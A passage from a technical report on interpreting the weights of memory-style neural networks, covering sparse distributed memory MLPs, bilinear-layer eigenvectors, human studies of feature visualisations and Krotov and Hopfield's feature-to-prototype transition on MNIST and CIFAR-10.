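where $X^{+}$ is the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that also exists for matrices that aren't square. If no training image is a combination of the others, $X^{+} = (X^{T}X)^{-1}X^{T}$, and $\alpha$ is the mixture of images that comes closest to $w$.

We can try this on the two images of class A from the previous section, $(0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$, whose dot product is 0.96. If training adds each of them five times to weights that start at zero, the result is $(7, 7, 0, 0)$, which has a dot product of 9.8 with each image. The formula gives

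$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 - 0.96^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.96 \\ -0.96 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 9.8 \\ 9.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is correct. But real weights start as random speckle. With the starting weights used before, $(0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5)$, the sum is $(7.1, 7.7, 0.5, 0.5)$, and the formula returns contributions of 3.8 and 6.8 even though both images still contributed 5. It attributes the speckle in the first two pixels to the images, and because the images are so similar, even a small difference between those pixels requires a large change in the coefficients. No mixture of the two images can account for the speckle in the last two pixels, so a remainder is left over.

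The class total of 10.6 is much closer to the true value of 10. Boukacem and colleagues also sum the coefficients of all images of the same digit, but they do so to make learning easier to plot.

A different problem arises when one image is a combination of others. Suppose the training set also contains $(0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)$, which lies halfway between the first two images, and a neuron's weights are a perfect copy of it. We can describe these weights as one copy of the third image, as about half of the first plus half of the second, or as any of infinitely many mixtures in between. The pseudo-inverse gives the mixture with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which here is about a third of each image, so a pure exemplar looks like an even blend of three images.

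This ambiguity is unavoidable when images outnumber pixels. MNIST images have 784 pixels, for example, so at most 784 of them can be linearly independent. Boukacem and colleagues avoided the problem by training on only 200 digits, 20 from each class. With all 60,000 MNIST images or 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the coefficients are not unique, and the pseudo-inverse will tend to make neurons look more blended than they are. A perfect reconstruction isn't evidence that a neuron's weights came from particular images either, because if the CIFAR-10 photographs span all 3,072 dimensions, some mixture of them reproduces any weight vector exactly, including random noise. For full datasets it would be safer to record each image's contribution during training, which is possible with SGD because its updates are multiples of the images. For 1,000 neurons and 50,000 images, this means storing 50 million numbers.

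### Placing weights and images on one map

UMAP, a method by McInnes and Healy (2018), displays high-dimensional vectors as points on a flat map. It finds the nearest neighbours of each vector in the original space and arranges the points so that neighbours lie close together. A neuron's address weights have as many entries as an input, so the same map can show both, and a viewer can check whether the neurons spread over the data.

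How well a network's neurons appear to cover the data may depend on whether the map is fitted to the data or to the neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried both with networks trained on ImageNet32 embeddings. When they fitted the map to CIFAR-10 embeddings and then added the neurons, two versions of the SDMLP covered the data well. When they fitted it to the neurons and then added the data, only the full SDMLP did.

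UMAP mainly preserves which points are close neighbours. The distance between clusters on the map, the size of a cluster and how tightly its points are packed may have little to do with the original data. Some distortion is inevitable in any flat map, because ten classes can all be equally far from one another in 784 dimensions, but at most three points can be equally far apart on a plane.

Even a neuron's closest neighbours on a map can be misleading. On Bricken and colleagues' map, one of the three photographs nearest to the frog neuron showed a horse, which they attribute to squeezing 3,072 dimensions into two. Boukacem and colleagues found a more misleading case. They fitted a map to all ten MNIST digits and used it to follow a network trained only on 1s, 4s and 7s. During training, the neurons moved into the cluster of 8s and split into two groups. One group then moved on to the cluster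 of 9s and split again. The neurons were blends of the training digits, and these blends happened to look like an 8 and a 9.

UMAP also places a new vector near its closest neighbours even if all of them are far away, so random speckle can land in the middle of a cluster. To show that neurons tile the data, we would need to measure distances in the original space, such as the cosine similarity between each image and its nearest neuron.

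### Votes and class entropy

The value weights, which the methods above don't use, can help distinguish prototypes from features. In Krotov and Hopfield's networks, most value weights are close to 1 or −1 by the end of training, so we can count a neuron's positive weights to see how many digits it votes for. A neuron that votes for one digit is more likely to be a prototype, and one that votes for four is more likely to be a feature. We can also use this count for data that we can't display as pictures, such as genomic data.

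Krotov and Hopfield also count how many neurons contribute strongly to each decision. For each test image, they find the neuron with the largest contribution to the output and count the others that contribute more than 0.9 times as much. If the contributions are 10, 9.5, 9.2 and 4, the count is two. In a network that compares inputs with prototypes, the count should usually be zero, because one good match decides the outcome. They report that their result doesn't depend on the exact choice of 0.9.

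In an SDMLP, votes can have any non-negative size, so the number of classes a neuron votes for depends on the cutoff. A neuron with a vote of 3 for frogs and 1 for trucks votes for both classes if the cutoff is 0.5, but only for frogs if it is 2. Only the differences between a neuron's votes affect the prediction, because softmax gives the same probabilities if we add a constant to every class's score. A neuron with a vote of 3 for all ten classes therefore has no effect.

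Votes show which classes a neuron supports, but not which images activate it. Bricken and colleagues measure the latter with the *class entropy* of a neuron. They run all CIFAR-10 training images through the network, record which neurons are among the top $k$ for each image, and calculate the share $p_c$ of each class among the images that activate a neuron. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c .$$

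If a neuron is active for 400 frogs, 50 cats and 50 deer, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy $H$ is about 0.64. A neuron that responds only to frogs has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to all ten classes has $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. The effective number of classes is $e^H$, which is about 1.9 in this example.

Bricken and colleagues summarize a whole layer by averaging its neurons' entropies, weighting each by how often the neuron is active. This weighting can change the result considerably. Suppose nine neurons each have an entropy of 0.5 and are active for 1% of images, while a tenth, greedy neuron has an entropy of 2.2 and is active for half of them. The plain average is 0.67, but the weighted average is 1.94. The weighted average better describes the neurons that are active when the network processes an image, while the plain average describes what to expect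 from a neuron picked at random for display.

Entropy is biased downwards for neurons that respond to few images. A neuron that is active for five random images has an average entropy of only about 1.35, although it has no class preference. With 10,000 neurons and $k = 1$, each neuron is active for five CIFAR-10 images on average, so a large layer can look specialised by chance. Low entropy also doesn't imply that a neuron recognises an object. A neuron that responds to blue backgrounds may be active almost only for aeroplanes and ships.

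### Eigenvectors of a bilinear layer

Interpreting weights one neuron at a time works best when few neurons are active. When hundreds contribute to every output, a combination of neurons may be more meaningful than any single one. With most activation functions, we can't calculate such combinations from the weights alone. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies bilinear layers, which make this possible.

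In a *bilinear layer*, each hidden neuron $a$ has two sets of address weights, $w_a$ and $z_a$, and its activation is the product of two dot products. With value weights $v_{ac}$, the output for class $c$ is

$$y_c = \sum_a v_{ac}\,(w_a \cdot x)(z_a \cdot x) = x^{T} Q_c\, x, \qquad Q_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a v_{ac}\,(w_a z_a^{T} + z_a w_a^{T}) .$$

The matrix $Q_c$ has one entry for every pair of inputs, which gives the effect of that pair on the score of class $c$. Because it is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the score becomes

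$$y_c = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern that the layer compares with the input. A match raises the class score if $\lambda_i$ is positive and lowers it if $\lambda_i$ is negative.

For example, suppose a neuron has $w = (1, 0)$, $z = (0, 1)$ and a value weight of 1, so its output is $x_1 x_2$. Its two weight images each show one bright pixel. The eigenvectors are $(0.71, 0.71)$ with eigenvalue 0.5 and $(0.71, -0.71)$ with eigenvalue −0.5. They show that the score rises when both pixels are bright and falls when they differ, which neither weight image shows. Many pairs of weights produce the same $Q_c$, since doubling $w$ and halving $z$ leaves it unchanged, so the eigenvectors describe what the layer computes more directly than the weights do.

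Unlike with ordinary weight images, squaring means that an input matching the positive regions of an eigenvector has the same effect as one matching the negative regions. An input that matches both has little effect, because the two parts cancel. The overall sign of the picture is arbitrary.

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains grey 28 by 28 pictures of ten kinds of clothing. The networks pass the pixels through a linear embedding before the bilinear layer, so the researchers project the eigenvectors back through the embedding to display them. For MNIST, the top positive eigenvector of each class shows a stroke typical of the digit or resembles the whole digit. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the lower part. Negative eigenvectors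 often show something that would turn the digit into another one, such as the stroke that turns a 4 into a 9. For Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs. By this report's definitions, most of these eigenvectors are parts and features, though some are prototypes.

Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Pictures of those eigenvectors therefore account for nearly all of the classifier's performance, which is more than most other methods explain.

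Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task with a known answer. They trained a network to decide whether a digit resembled either a particular image of a 1 or its negative. The decomposition found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector closely matched the target image. Stronger regularisation removed the eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues, which had fitted quirks of the training data.

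Regularisation strongly affects how recognisable the pictures are. Without it, the eigenvectors emphasise stray pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training images makes the eigenvectors look more like digits, whereas dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, has little effect. In a network trained without noise, the stray pixels reflected a real weakness. Pearce and colleagues made the network misclassify images by changing only edge pixels that contain ink in fewer than 1% of images.

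For each top eigenvector, the pseudo-inverse gives an input mask that activates that eigenvector and none of the other top ones. For an eigenvector that looks like a 3, the mask doesn't look like a 3, yet adding it to other digits makes the network classify them as 3s far more often than adding a scrambled version does. The input that activates an eigenvector most selectively therefore doesn't necessarily resemble it.

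The method's main drawback is that eigenvectors must be perpendicular, even if the patterns the network learned are not. Suppose a class score is $(p \cdot x)^2 + (q \cdot x)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are copies of two training images of a 4 with a cosine similarity of 0.9. The eigenvectors are then proportional to $p + q$ and $p - q$, with eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1. The first is a blurred average 4 that looks like a prototype, although the network contains two exemplars. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that perpendicularity may limit interpretability when many eigenvalues are large, and that an eigenvector need not have a single meaning. In deeper networks, we would also need to know which output directions are meaningful before decomposing anything.

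The procedure may not require an exactly bilinear layer. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) applies it to a layer with a modified quadratic activation. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the layer's most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to those of a bilinear layer, and the less important ones had a similarity of at least 0.5.

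### Testing with people

Whether a picture "looks like a frog" is a human judgement, usually made by someone who hopes to find a frog. An experiment can instead test whether people who have seen the picture can predict which new images will activate a neuron, as they should be able to if the picture explains that neuron.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of explanation for units inside Inception V1, a deep network trained to classify photographs. One consists of photographs that activate the unit strongly. The other consists of *feature visualisations*, synthetic images that an algorithm creates by repeatedly changing pixels to increase the unit's activation. On each trial, a participant studied up to nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating reference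 images, then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit more, a task on which guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to chance without reference images. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. With only one reference image, the scores fell to 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and units researchers selected as especially interpretable were only slightly easier than random ones. The experiments had only 10 and 23 participants, and used photographs with extreme activations to make the task as easy as possible.

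The comparison is relevant to weight images because, when a neuron connects directly to the pixels and inputs have unit length, feature visualisation without extra constraints would reproduce the neuron's weight image. The photographs in the comparison correspond to the top activating images described above. None of the studies described here tested weight images, but they are a reason to show both weight images and top activating images.

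*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) reports a harder test, in which people predicted how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with feature visualisations and 60% without any. Simpler visualisations helped about as much.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is the largest of these studies. It repeated the two-choice test on 767 randomly selected units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. Scores didn't improve with larger networks or training sets, and people scored lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet (the Inception V1 network from the first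 study).

They then made the task harder for two of the networks by using photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the most extreme ones. This small change sharply reduced the scores, and with synthetic images people did little better than guessing. The participants had evidently learned which images activate a unit most strongly, but much less about its ordinary behaviour. Looking at three images out of 500 has the same weakness.

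Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether units that respond to fewer images are easier to understand, and found no meaningful relationship. This is evidence against assuming that sparse activity alone makes a neuron interpretable. But none of the nine networks was trained with Top-K activation, so this result can't establish whether competition during training would make units easier to understand.

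The same test would be easy to adapt to memory layers. Participants would see a neuron's weight image and choose which of two photographs activates the neuron more. The photographs would be drawn from the whole range of activations. Another group would see the average image of the neuron's most common class instead. If the second group did equally well, the weight image would contain little useful information beyond the class.

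### Controls

Before concluding that a layer has learned prototypes, we need to rule out that the pictures reflect how the neurons were selected, how the weights were displayed or the dataset. Selection is the simplest to deal with, because we can display random neurons. Bricken and colleagues display nine per network, and Krotov and Hopfield display 25. Even if all nine neurons look like objects, up to 28% of the layer might not, at a confidence level of 95%. With 25 neurons, the limit is 11%. It also matters whether the sample includes dead neurons, which Bricken and colleagues leave out of their comparisons.

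Measuring an untrained network in the same way shows how much of a result comes from the method. Its weight images should look like speckle, but its other measurements may look less random. The photographs that most activate a random neuron may all be bright or have similar backgrounds, and because such photographs are more common in some classes than others, the neuron's class entropy may be low without any training. If untrained neurons had an average class entropy of 1.8, a trained average of 1.6 would show only a small effect of training.

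Comparing the weights with class averages and k-means centres tests whether the network has learned more than averaging the training images would produce. The average of all frog photographs is a brownish blur, and a weight image that resembles particular frogs no more closely than this average does is at most a very general prototype. K-means uses no labels and is a stricter comparison because it can have as many centres as the layer has neurons. If its centres look just as much like animals, the recognisable weight images result from averaging similar photographs, and the classification task had little to do with them. Comparing each neuron with its nearest training image, its nearest k-means centre and its class average would also help to distinguish exemplars from prototypes.

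Finally, a result should hold for several random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and the order of the training images. Pearce and colleagues trained five networks of each size and found cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between their top eigenvectors. Individual patterns can be less stable. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), which decomposes the activations of language models, reports that the recovered subspace is stable even though the individual dictionary atoms differ between runs. A memory layer could behave similarly, with each run dividing the same region of frog images differently among its neurons. Neurons are also harder to compare across runs than eigenvectors because they have no natural order, so each must be paired with its closest match in the other network. Among 10,000 candidates, the closest match may be quite similar by chance.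 Comparing two runs of k-means with different seeds would show how much similarity to expect.

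## What the weights look like after training on CIFAR-10 pixels

Bricken and colleagues trained an SDMLP directly on CIFAR-10 pixels, picked neurons at random and displayed their address weights as images. They could make out a bird, a frog and several deer and horses. The weights of a ReLU network trained on the same photographs, shown alongside for comparison, don't look like any object. The SDMLP was trained only to predict class labels, so the animal images are a by-product of training.

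*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* concludes that SDMLP weights are "often highly interpretable" when the network learns from pixels. Its pictures of the weights show that a memory layer can learn weights that look like animals, but it is much less certain how often this happens and which of the SDMLP's rules are responsible.

### How many neurons look like animals

The sample is very small. Bricken and colleagues mention ten neurons in their text and nine in the caption, and they don't say how many they consider recognisable. If "multiple deer and horses" means at least two of each, then at least six of the neurons show an animal. For six out of nine, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole layer that shows an animal is 30% to 93%. At the lower end, most neurons would not look like anything recognisable.

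The people who judged the pictures had also trained the network and knew the ten class names. Knowing the classes makes a vague picture easier to name. Someone who knows them will probably call a brown shape on long thin legs a deer or a horse, whereas someone who doesn't might see a table.

The animals they name don't include cats or dogs, and they name no vehicles, although four of the ten classes are aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks. If recognisable neurons were equally likely to show any class, six random ones would all show animals only about 5% of the time. Vehicles may be missing because cars and trucks come in many colours, which could make a blend of them harder to recognise than a blend of brown deer. With so few neurons, their absence could also be chance.

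Even when researchers pick neurons at random, they can still choose the network whose neurons look best. The published code of Bricken and colleagues contains a separate experiment that trains an SDMLP with 10,000 neurons on CIFAR-10 pixels "to learn nice receptive fields". A neuron's receptive field is the pattern it responds to, which here is its address weights. If the published pictures come from that run, they may look better than those of the 1,000-neuron networks used in many of the other experiments. The average neuron in the larger layer blends a tenth as many images, which should make its picture sharper.

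### The frog neuron

Bricken and colleagues examine one neuron more closely. They chose it because its weights look like a frog, so it isn't a random example. The three training images that activate it most show similar frogs, and the researchers interpret its weights as a superposition, or blend, of such images. The three photographs nearest to the neuron on their UMAP map include the horse mentioned earlier, so they are weaker evidence than the images that activate it most.

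The three frog images show that the neuron prefers images like these, but not how many frog images are reflected in its weights. In the same appendix, Bricken and colleagues write that neurons specialise in "specific examples within the class", which would make them exemplars rather than prototypes.

The neuron's similarities to the training images would help to settle this. Suppose $m$ images of unit length all have cosine similarity $s$ to each other, and a neuron's weights are their rescaled sum. The neuron's similarity to each image in the blend is then

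$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)s}{m}} .$$

Its similarity to an image outside the blend, which also has similarity $s$ to every image in it, is

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)s}} .$$

With $s = 0.8$, this gives:

| Images in the blend | Similarity to an image in the blend | Similarity to an image outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

A neuron that stores an exemplar has one nearly perfect match, and similarity drops clearly after it. For a blend of 50 images, that drop almost disappears. Real photographs vary much more than this, so the three images that activate a blended neuron most may not be the ones that shaped it. Bricken and colleagues show the images without their similarities, so readers can't tell how many frog images the neuron blends.

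A neuron whose weights are a blend of photographs responds to many different frogs, as long as they are in the same place, face the same way and have similar colours. Such specialised neurons have been compared to the hypothetical "grandmother neuron", a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a grandmother neuron would respond to the same person from any angle and in any clothes.

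### A map of preferred classes

Another figure shows the whole layer rather than a handful of neurons. Bricken and colleagues plotted photographs and neurons together on one UMAP map, colouring each photograph by its class and each neuron by the class that activates it most. They interpret the map as showing that neurons tile the regions of the data they respond to.

However, the map doesn't show neurons trained on pixels, because Bricken and colleagues reused one they had fitted to CIFAR-10 embeddings from a ConvMixer, a deep network they had first trained on ImageNet32. A simple classifier can sort these embeddings into the ten classes with 93% accuracy, so the ConvMixer has already largely separated the classes. The map therefore can't show whether neurons also divide up by class when they learn from pixels.

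Matching colours are also weaker evidence than they seem. The images that activate a neuron most are the ones closest to its weights, so if the map keeps neighbours together, the neuron will tend to appear among images of its own colour, regardless of what it has learned. The colours don't show how strong each preference is, either. If 15% of the images a neuron responds to are frogs and about 9% come from each of the other classes, it gets the same colour as a neuron that responds only to frogs.

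Bricken and colleagues show a map without class colours for the network trained on pixels. This network's neurons fit the photographs more tightly than the neurons of the networks trained on ImageNet32 embeddings. We should expect a closer fit, because this network learned from the same photographs that appear on the map.

### The comparison with a ReLU network

The ReLU network differs from the SDMLP in at least four ways that could affect the pictures. Each of its neurons learns from almost the whole training set instead of a few similar images. Its weights can be negative, and the four-pixel example showed that removing negative weights can be enough to make a contrast between classes look like an image. Its weights have no fixed length, so nothing forces the initial speckle to shrink. Each neuron also has a bias, which can serve as a threshold for separating classes even if the neuron's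 weights are not close to any image.

These four differences allow 16 combinations, and the figure shows two of them. To count dead neurons, Bricken and colleagues also trained an SDMLP on CIFAR-10 pixels with negative weights allowed and the GABA switch in place. This is the control for clipping suggested earlier, and its weights would help to separate the causes. Neither the paper nor Bricken's thesis, which reprints the paper's main text, shows those weights. Both also omit class averages and k-means centres, so we can't judge whether the SDMLP's animals are clearer than those that simple averaging would produce.

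The ReLU weights may also contain pictures that are too faint to see, and blurring them would be an easy test. Replacing each weight with the average of the five-by-five block around it reduces independent noise to a fifth of its size but preserves smooth patterns, such as a bright patch in the centre. If the blurred ReLU weights showed animals too, the SDMLP's rules would mainly have removed speckle. If they showed only blotches, this would support the claim that the two networks learn different things.

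Dead neurons are another possible source of speckle. Bricken and colleagues found that Adam and RMSProp killed up to 95% of the neurons in a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, with little effect on its accuracy, whereas SGD killed none, with or without momentum. They say they exclude dead neurons from their analyses of trained networks, so dead neurons probably don't explain the speckle in the published pictures. But anyone who repeated the comparison with Adam and sampled from all neurons would mostly see ReLU neurons that no longer respond to anything.

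Sparse activity can also produce weights that look like simple patterns instead of animals, even on CIFAR-10 pixels. In another chapter of his thesis, Bricken describes a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to remove random noise from CIFAR-10 images. Training with noise lowers the biases, so fewer neurons respond to each image, even without a Top-K rule. The weights of the 125 neurons that responded most to a picture of a car included Gabor filters, which are small striped patches that respond to edges, and centre-surround patterns, which are spots with a contrasting ring.

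This network reconstructs images instead of classifying them, and it has biases and signed weights, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. But it does rule out the simplest explanation of the SDMLP's pictures, which is that whole animals appear whenever few neurons respond to each photograph.

### The price in accuracy

Bricken and colleagues also tested how well networks perform when trained on pixels. They trained each network on ImageNet32, reset its value weights and trained it on the five successive CIFAR-10 tasks described earlier, for 2,000 epochs each. The table gives accuracy on all ten classes after the last task, averaged over five ways of splitting the classes, next to the results for embeddings. Some networks use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks.

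| Network | Pixels | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| SDMLP, 10,000 neurons, $k = 10$ | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| SDMLP, 1,000 neurons, $k = 1$ | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| SDMLP with EWC, 10,000 neurons, $k = 10$ | 0.32 (unfinished run) | 0.86 |
| EWC alone, 1,000 neurons | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Network trained on all ten classes together, 10,000 neurons | 0.53 | 0.93 |

The SDMLP with 10,000 neurons did best among the networks that learned the tasks one after another, but this ranking may not be reliable because Bricken and colleagues didn't tune EWC for pixels and the network with $k = 1$ hadn't finished learning. After the 2,000 epochs of the first task, that network's accuracy was about 10%, half of what a network can reach by learning two of the ten classes. Bricken and colleagues think it could do better with more epochs or a higher learning rate.

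According to the published code, the network trained on all classes together is an ordinary ReLU network, so the gap between 42% and 53% combines the effects of forgetting and a different architecture. It therefore doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by making the weights interpretable. The 42% also comes from a different network than the one pictured, which Bricken and colleagues describe as trained directly on CIFAR-10. They don't report the pictured network's accuracy.

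Their experiments without successive tasks are more relevant. With fixed inputs, whether pixels or embeddings, the SDMLP always reached a lower accuracy than an equivalent ReLU network, even with a large $k$. They attribute this to the SDMLP's weights having to stay near the data, while the ReLU network can use whatever weights and biases best separate the classes. If they are right, the lower accuracy is hard to avoid, because the same constraint that makes a neuron's weights resemble photographs also prevents it from ignoring the parts of a photograph that don't help with classification.

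In one experiment, training a ConvMixer on CIFAR-10 together with an SDMLP layer on top eliminated the loss of accuracy. With at least 250 active neurons ($k \geq 250$), the combined network matched one with a ReLU layer, whether the SDMLP layer had 1,000 or 10,000 neurons. The ConvMixer could adapt its output to suit the memory layer. On ImageNet32, however, accuracy still dropped even with 2,500 of 10,000 neurons active. We also can't display the weights of an SDMLP layer trained this way as images.

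Training on pixels instead of embeddings lowers accuracy far more than using a memory layer seems to. A ReLU network trained on all ten classes reaches 93% on embeddings and 53% on pixels. Much of this difference comes from a limitation that the SDMLP shares with every network that compares the whole image with a fixed pattern.

### Why templates fail when objects move

A neuron connected to every pixel works as a *template* that checks whether particular colours appear in particular places. Suppose a template perfectly matches a frog whose body is a bright rectangle 20 pixels wide on a black background. If the frog moves four pixels to the right, its body still overlaps the template's by 80%, but an eye two pixels wide no longer overlaps the template's eye at all. A neuron that blends frogs in slightly different positions therefore keeps the body but loses the eyes, which is one reason to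 expect blurry weight images.

Larger movements need additional templates. Suppose a template still matches a frog that has shifted by up to two pixels in each direction, so it covers a five-by-five block of positions. A 16-by-16-pixel frog can be in 17 positions along each side of a CIFAR-10 image, which requires four templates per side, or 16 in total. In a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, a common size for larger networks, the same frog can be in 209 positions along each side, which requires 42 templates per side, or 1,764 in total, and each template has 49 times as many weights. Other frogs, poses and sizes would need more templates.

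Poses cause a similar problem. Averaging photographs of left-facing and right-facing horses produces a horse with a head at each end. Unlike a classifier with one template per class, a Top-K layer can avoid this by using different neurons for the two directions, since a horse facing left may not be among the best matches for a neuron that has learned horses facing right. But each additional kind of variation multiplies the number of templates, and each template has less training data because it learns only from the images that match it.

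Templates also include the background. If half the squared length of a unit-length image comes from the background, a perfectly matching frog contributes only 0.5 to the cosine similarity, and the rest depends on the leaves or sand around it. A neuron whose weights look like a frog may therefore respond more strongly to a horse on brown grass than to a frog on white paper.

Small images with one large object in the middle avoid many of these difficulties. MNIST digits are centred on a blank background, and the clothes in Fashion-MNIST fill the frame in a standard position. In Bricken and colleagues' experiments, networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, trained on pixels from all classes together, reached 98% on MNIST and 90% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 53% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 photographs usually show a single object too, but its position, pose, colour and background vary. The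 datasets differ in several ways, so the results don't show how much of the drop comes from changes in object position.

Convolutional networks handle changes in an object's position by comparing the same small set of weights with every position in the image. The same edge detector therefore works everywhere, and later layers can combine edges into larger patterns. The embeddings from ConvMixer, a convolutional network, make the classes much easier to separate, but each has only 256 entries, none of which corresponds to a pixel. An SDMLP neuron trained on them may respond to frogs in many more positions and poses, but reshaping its address weights no longer produces a picture of a frog.

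## How the activation function decides between features and prototypes

Neurons can also compete without a Top-K cutoff if the activation function amplifies strong matches much more than weak ones. Krotov and Hopfield built a family of digit classifiers in which one number, $n$, controls this amplification. At $n = 2$ the hidden layer is an ordinary ReLU layer, and its weight images don't look like digits. At $n = 30$ most of the weight images show a digit or a large part of one.

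### Dense associative memory

The family comes from the Hopfield network, a model of associative memory from 1982. Each of its $N$ neurons has the value 1 or −1, and for images there is one neuron per pixel. The network stores $K$ patterns, $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^K$, and assigns an energy to every state $\sigma$ of its neurons, which is low near the stored patterns. To retrieve a pattern, it starts from a damaged version and flips neurons one at a time until no flip lowers the energy.

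The energy depends on the *overlap* $\xi^\mu \cdot \sigma$ between the state and each pattern. This dot product is $N$ for a perfect match and close to zero for an unrelated random pattern. The original network squares the overlaps, adds them up and takes minus half the total. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a function that can be much steeper:

$$E = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{K} F(\xi^\mu \cdot \sigma), \qquad F(x) = \begin{cases} x^n & x \ge 0 \\ 0 & x < 0. \end{cases}$$

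A network with this energy is a *dense associative memory*, and $n$ is its steepness.

Krotov and Hopfield's first reason for using a steeper function was to store more patterns. Every unrelated pattern adds a little noise to the energy, and if the network only squares the overlaps, the noise from many patterns soon hides the signal from the correct one. The original network, with $N$ neurons, can store about $0.14N$ random patterns, or about 110 for images with 784 pixels. If the network instead raises the overlaps to a higher power $n$, the limit grows in proportion to $N^{n-1}$. In one simulation, they stored 2,000 random patterns in 100 neurons and started the network from 10,000 random states. At $n = 2$ and $n = 3$, it couldn't recover the patterns. At $n = 4$ it usually reached one exactly, and from $n = 5$ it always did.

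To classify digits, they treat the label as a missing part of the pattern. Each pattern has 784 entries for the pixels and ten for the classes. The network receives the pixels, sets all ten class neurons to −1 and updates each of them once, by comparing the energy with that neuron off and on. A single class entry changes the overlap very little, so the difference between the two energies is nearly proportional to the derivative of $F$. Up to a scaling factor, the score of class $\alpha$ for an image $v$ is

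$$c_\alpha = \tanh\Big[\sum_\mu \xi^\mu_\alpha\, F'(\xi^\mu \cdot v)\Big].$$

This is a network with one hidden layer. Each pattern, or *memory*, is a hidden neuron. The pattern's pixel entries are the neuron's address weights, and its class entries are the neuron's value weights. The activation function is $F'$, which is proportional to $x^{n-1}$ for positive $x$, so it is a ReLU at $n = 2$ and half a parabola at $n = 3$. The classifier learns its patterns by gradient descent instead of having someone choose them.

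### Why a steep function favours whole digits

Suppose one memory has an overlap of 300 with an image and another has an overlap of 200. The activation function makes the first memory's contribution $1.5^{\,n-1}$ times as large as the second's. This ratio is 1.5 at $n = 2$, about 2,200 at $n = 20$ and about 128,000 at $n = 30$.

At $n = 2$, two memories with overlaps of 200 that favour a 9 can outweigh one with an overlap of 300 that favours a 4. Many moderate matches can decide the class together, and none of them has to look like the digit. At $n = 20$, in a network with 2,000 memories, one with an overlap of 300 would contribute more than the other 1,999 combined, even if each of them had an overlap of 200. The best match therefore has to contain everything the network needs to recognise the digit. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) makes the more general point that changing $F$ changes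 the kind of computation the network performs, as well as increasing its capacity.

A steep function also favors whole digits over parts. Weights stay between −1 and 1, so if a memory contains a pen stroke covering 100 pixels and is zero everywhere else, its overlap can't exceed 100. A blurred whole digit, including its background, can easily exceed that. At $n = 2$ the stroke still contributes in proportion to its overlap, but at $n = 30$ it has almost no influence if any whole digit fits reasonably well.

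Steepness affects learning in a similar way. As in the SDMLP, each update adds multiples of training images to a memory's address weights, but here each multiple includes the slope of the activation function, which is proportional to the overlap to the power $n-2$. At $n = 2$ the slope is the same for all positive overlaps, so a poor match can change a memory as much as a good one. At $n = 30$, other things being equal, an image with an overlap of 300 has about 85,000 times as much influence as one with an overlap of 200. The memory becomes a sum of images that already resemble it, and these usually resemble each other.

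### From features to prototypes on MNIST

Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 memories on MNIST for 3,000 epochs and displayed random memories from four of the networks. They call the change from small to large $n$ the *feature-to-prototype transition*.

| $n$ | What the weight images show | Test error of the network shown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Patterns that could help to recognise several digits | 1.51% |
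| 3 | Similar patterns | 1.44% |
| 20 | Many recognisable digits | 1.61% |
| 30 | Mostly whole digits or large portions of them, and a few features | 1.80% |

The votes change in the same direction. At small $n$, most memories vote for three to five digits, while at $n = 30$, more than 40% vote for exactly one. More than half may still vote for several digits or for none, so the transition looks more complete in the weight images than in the votes. For example, a memory that looks like a 4 might also vote for 9. The count also ignores votes below 0.99, so it may miss some memories that weakly favour one digit.

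The other measure is the number of memories, besides the strongest, that contribute more than 0.9 times as much as the strongest does. At small $n$, many test images have several such memories. At $n = 30$, more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images have none, so a single memory dominates the decision.

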